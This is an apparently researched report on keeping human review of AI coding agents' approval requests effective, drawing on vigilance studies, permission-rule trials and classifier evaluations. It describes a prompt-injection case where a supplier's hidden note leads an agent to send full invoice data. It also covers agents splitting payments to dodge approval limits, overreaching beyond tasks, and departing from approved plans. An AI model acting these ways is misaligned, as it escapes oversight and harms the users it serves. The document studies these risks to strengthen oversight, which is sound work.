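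The models could be tested more directly. Perret and colleagues propose letting people pay to verify an AI's advice while experimenters vary how often the advice is right. Biswas proposes varying whether people see their peers verify answers or accept them unchecked, then measuring how often they verify the answers they receive themselves. Usage data from coding agents show that people switch off approval prompts, but not whether they are copying others, so the data can't replace such an experiment.

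## Which measures keep human checking effective over repeated use?

Telling people to be careful does not keep them checking. Mackworth's high-alert warnings did not change how many clock skips people caught, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent automation bias. More promising measures give reviewers information about their own performance, change the work they do, or change the requests they receive. Mitchell and colleagues compiled an inventory of such measures but did not test them.

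### Showing reviewers how they are doing

In Robison and colleagues' experiments, periodic scores slowed the vigilance decrement in two groups of students but not in a third, at a more selective university. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers included the students' results on reasoning tests and found that scores helped the lowest performers most and made almost no difference to the highest.

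Students who saw their scores reported no more motivation than those who didn't, so scores probably don't work mainly by motivating people. Robison and colleagues suspect that people often fail to notice their own decline and that a score makes it visible. Earlier studies they review support this idea, since people who rated their own performance during a task also declined less, and the benefit of feedback sometimes lasted after it stopped, even on another day. Soldiers who trained with feedback to spot improvised explosive devices did better than others on a later test without feedback, although their performance still fell during the test. But false scores also helped in some experiments, so part of the benefit may come from expecting a score.

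A reviewer can get a score on the job only if somebody knows the right answers, and one way to ensure that is to plant errors. Airport security software, for example, adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners whether they spotted them. The developer of an AI agent could plant dangerous commands among the agent's requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

Planted errors also make harmful-looking requests less rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the developer plants one error in every 100 requests, the reviewer sees about 11 per 1,000 instead of one. In the baggage-search research, short periods when targets were common and people got feedback helped them find rare targets, though false alarms also rose.

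Planting errors to test reviewers fails if they learn to recognise the planted errors instead of dangerous requests in general. If the planted errors are obvious, the catch rate will also overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. In Anthropic's experiment, people did worse on the commands that the classifier had missed.

Exposing people to a machine's failures during training can improve their later checking. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that operators who had experienced such failures in training checked the machine's advice more thoroughly afterwards. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment likewise fixed more silent defects after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. It is unclear how long either effect lasts once the machine has worked well for months.

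### Changing the reviewer's job

Another approach is to hand the automated task back to the person from time to time. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people caught more of the automation's failures after a period of doing the task by hand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI so that somebody still understands the work well enough to oversee it. Skill seems to matter for checking, since advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. But working by hand gives up some of the time the AI saves, and writing code is not the same as practice at spotting dangerous commands.

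Rotating reviewers reduces the load on each one. In the earlier worked example, a single reviewer who receives 30 random requests a day catches 10% of the harmful ones, and the requests produce a net loss of 22.5 units. If three reviewers receive ten each, the catch rate rises to 50% and the requests produce a net gain of 7.5 units. These figures follow from the assumed fatigue curve and leave out the time each reviewer needs to learn what the agent is doing. Rotation also does little against complacency if all three reviewers have come to trust the same agent.

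Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people should not review work if they benefit from its approval. This would remove one motive for approving requests without checking them carefully, but it would prevent most developers from reviewing their own agents.

Making people answer before they see the AI's answer is meant to keep the AI from shaping their judgment. It also gives them something to compare with the AI's answer, so they can learn about its reliability even if nobody tells them the correct answer. But Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke point out in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that people still have to make sense of an analysis they took no part in, by reasoning backward from its conclusion.

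People may also give up their first answer once the AI argues against it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an October 2026 trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, had 50 professional analysts work with a coding agent on a policy question. For each of four analytical decisions, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even when an analyst had already taken a side, the agent's preference raised the likelihood of switching by 53 percentage points.

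The trial suggests that a first answer offers limited protection against a persuasive agent, although it didn't require anyone to commit to an answer first. Switching was not necessarily a mistake, because both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly. The analysts' accounts would not have revealed the agent's influence, since 77% repeated its arguments when justifying their choices but only 15% mentioned the agent.

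Having people answer before they see the AI's answer works better for diagnoses and plans than for single commands, because a developer who worked out every command in advance would be doing much of the agent's job. People may resist this measure even where it fits. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users tend to dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

### Fewer requests

An agent takes too many actions for people to read them all, so somebody has to choose which ones people will look at. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

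Asking for approval less often doesn't help if the agent drops the wrong requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates several rules for when to ask, with a reviewer who becomes more likely to approve after each request. The best rule depends on how fast the researchers assume the reviewer tires, so the paper concludes only that fewer requests help if the remaining ones matter. An agent that may make small payments without asking can also avoid approval by splitting a large payment into small ones. In the simulation, this worked every time until the researchers limited the total, after which it never worked.

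An experiment with people gives a less encouraging result for better selection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared three ways of supervising the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions and seven went beyond its task. One group approved every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, including all seven overreaching ones. A third group wrote rules in advance:

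| | Approve every action | Approve flagged actions | Write rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching requests approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The AI model's selection raised the share of requests that mattered from 39% to 70% and saved some time, but people did not catch more of them. The six-point difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. Perhaps selection didn't improve the catch rate because 18 requests are too few to tire anyone. It might help more with an agent that makes hundreds of requests a day, or with one that, like FALCON, adjusts its requests to the reviewer's workload.

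### Why user-written rules blocked less

The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Rules like these should protect people from their own later inattention, because a "never" rule works even when nobody is paying attention. But participants put off most of the decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10.

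The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 went to participants as requests, and they approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible, because three of the four categories included actions the task required, and "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. But every private-information request in the simulated day was overreaching, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking anything the task required. Participants couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for that category.

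It is harder to explain why they then approved more than the other groups. Part of the reason may be that people inclined to refuse chose "never", which would leave mostly permissive people to answer the requests. But that can't be the only reason, because 60% of all overreaching actions in this group went ahead, including those the rules settled automatically, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Writing rules may also have made people feel that they had already set the limits. The study can't test this, but it does show that people often didn't keep to their stated intentions. Participants approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions that, before the task, they had said the agent should never take.

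Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so the third group had no sign that its protection was weaker. The session took about 11 minutes and had no real consequences. People might write firmer rules after an agent had cost them money.

The study suggests narrower rules as a remedy. An agent that notices a user repeatedly approving messages to one person could offer a rule that allows messages to that person only. This would make rules easier to write, but if the user had approved the earlier messages carelessly, the rule would let the agent keep sending such messages without review.

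### Plans and consequences

An approval request often gives the reviewer too little information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 incident reports partly to uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run.

Approving a plan instead of each step gives people fewer decisions and more information about each one. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, though not only because plans are dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and file edits come with the most informative displays, while most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Rejection rates don't measure how many harmful plans people catch. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user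 approves it, and Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do.

Reviewers can catch some dangers only by connecting a request with earlier steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file and ask permission to send it. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of practitioners said they check the file a request names and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title, but neither habit would reveal the problem here.

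Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested prompts for such cases with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four designs. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests:

| What the prompt shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
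| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from extra information. The last design only organised that information, for example by stating that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. Its advantage over the full log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the data are also compatible with no difference. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with either design.

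The extra information also takes time to read. Compared with the short description, the last design added about 17 seconds per request and raised the catch rate by 31 percentage points. If a harmful action wastes ten hours, the design saves more time than it takes when more than about one request in 650 is harmful, not counting the harmless requests that people wrongly refuse. Detailed prompts are therefore best for actions that a filter has already found risky, and would waste time if shown before every routine command.

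The 20-minute sessions can't show whether people keep reading these prompts. Half the requests were harmful, so volunteers had good reason to read closely. After hundreds of accurate, reassuring statements of consequences, a reviewer might skim them just as they now skim commands.

The design also depends on software that identifies the consequences correctly. In a separate test without people, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions directly instead of informing a reviewer, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

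### Telling a good AI from an inattentive reviewer

A company that adopts any of these measures needs to know whether checking has improved, and the approval rate can't tell it. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *q* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer rejects. Then

approval rate = 1 − *p* × *q* − (1 − *p*) × *f*

Many combinations give the same result. Each of the following produces an approval rate of 97%:

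| Harmful requests | Catch rate | Harmless requests rejected | Harmful actions approved per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | 0 |
| 3% | 100% | None | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | None | 20 |
| 30% | 10% | None | 270 |

Changes over time are just as ambiguous, as with the reviews of AI code on GitHub.

Mitchell and colleagues propose other warning signs. Review time may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. The reviewer may also stop asking for more information as the stakes rise. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's explanations become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires, since this could mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight.

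None of these signs is conclusive. Experienced reviewers may read faster because they know what to look for. Catch rates on planted errors are more direct evidence and can help explain the other signs. If overrides fall but the reviewer still catches as many planted errors, the AI has probably improved, but if the catch rate falls too, the reviewer has probably become less attentive.

A company can also use planted errors to estimate how many harmful actions reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers override 3% of requests, and a second look shows that two-thirds of the overridden actions were harmful. Reviewers have caught 20 harmful actions per 1,000 requests. If they catch 60% of planted errors, they missed about 13 other harmful actions, but if they catch only 20%, they missed about 80. The estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

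Measuring one person's catch rate also takes many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true rate from about 39% to 78%. Pooling results across a team gives a more precise estimate and makes it harder to use the data against individuals. This matters because such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and people may learn to satisfy the measure, as Mitchell and colleagues warn. A reviewer judged on review time can leave a request open while doing something else, and one judged on overrides can reject harmless actions.

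### Handing routine review to software

Automated checks don't tire, and in Anthropic's experiment they caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Testing can also improve them. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks to test the Claude Code classifier before and after Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier is now meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants such an action has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

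The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used tasks where the extent of the user's permission was unclear. It found a significantly higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had reported, particularly because the classifier didn't check some file edits. An automated check can also repeat, for every user, a mistake that someone on a team of human reviewers might notice.

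Automatic review is now the default mode for Claude Code in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users who keep it no longer read routine commands, so they get less practice at recognising unusual ones and see less of what the agent does. The loss may be small for users who had already stopped reading commands, but it is greater for careful reviewers, who may have to judge a difficult request after weeks without seeing any.

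Asking people to watch for the classifier's mistakes would not preserve that skill. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier stops 89% of the harmful ones. It would miss one about every 45 working days, and a person would have to look through roughly 9,000 actions to find it. Targets in the vigilance experiments were far more common. People would probably contribute more by reviewing plans, testing finished work and approving high-stakes changes, which Anthropic still recommends. To stay in practice, they could occasionally spend a session approving actions themselves, with some planted errors and immediate feedback.

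### What has lasted longer than one session

Feedback has the best evidence of a lasting benefit among these measures, because some of the experiments that Robison and colleagues review found better performance on a later day, though their own experiments took 9 to 18 minutes. The trials of user-written rules and consequence prompts each lasted one session, so they could not show what happens once people get used to these measures. Automatic review has run in real projects for months, but Anthropic's data compare how often serious harm occurred, not how well users can still check the agent's work. Making colleagues' checks visible restored verification in Biswas's simulation, but there is no comparable trial with people.

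Longer trials are feasible. Evans and colleagues added test mammograms to a hospital's normal work for nine months, though they did this to measure how many cancers radiologists missed, not to improve their performance. A software company could do the same with planted commands. It would need about 95 at the start and another 95 six months later to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%. If 24 developers each saw one a week, each set of 95 would take a month.
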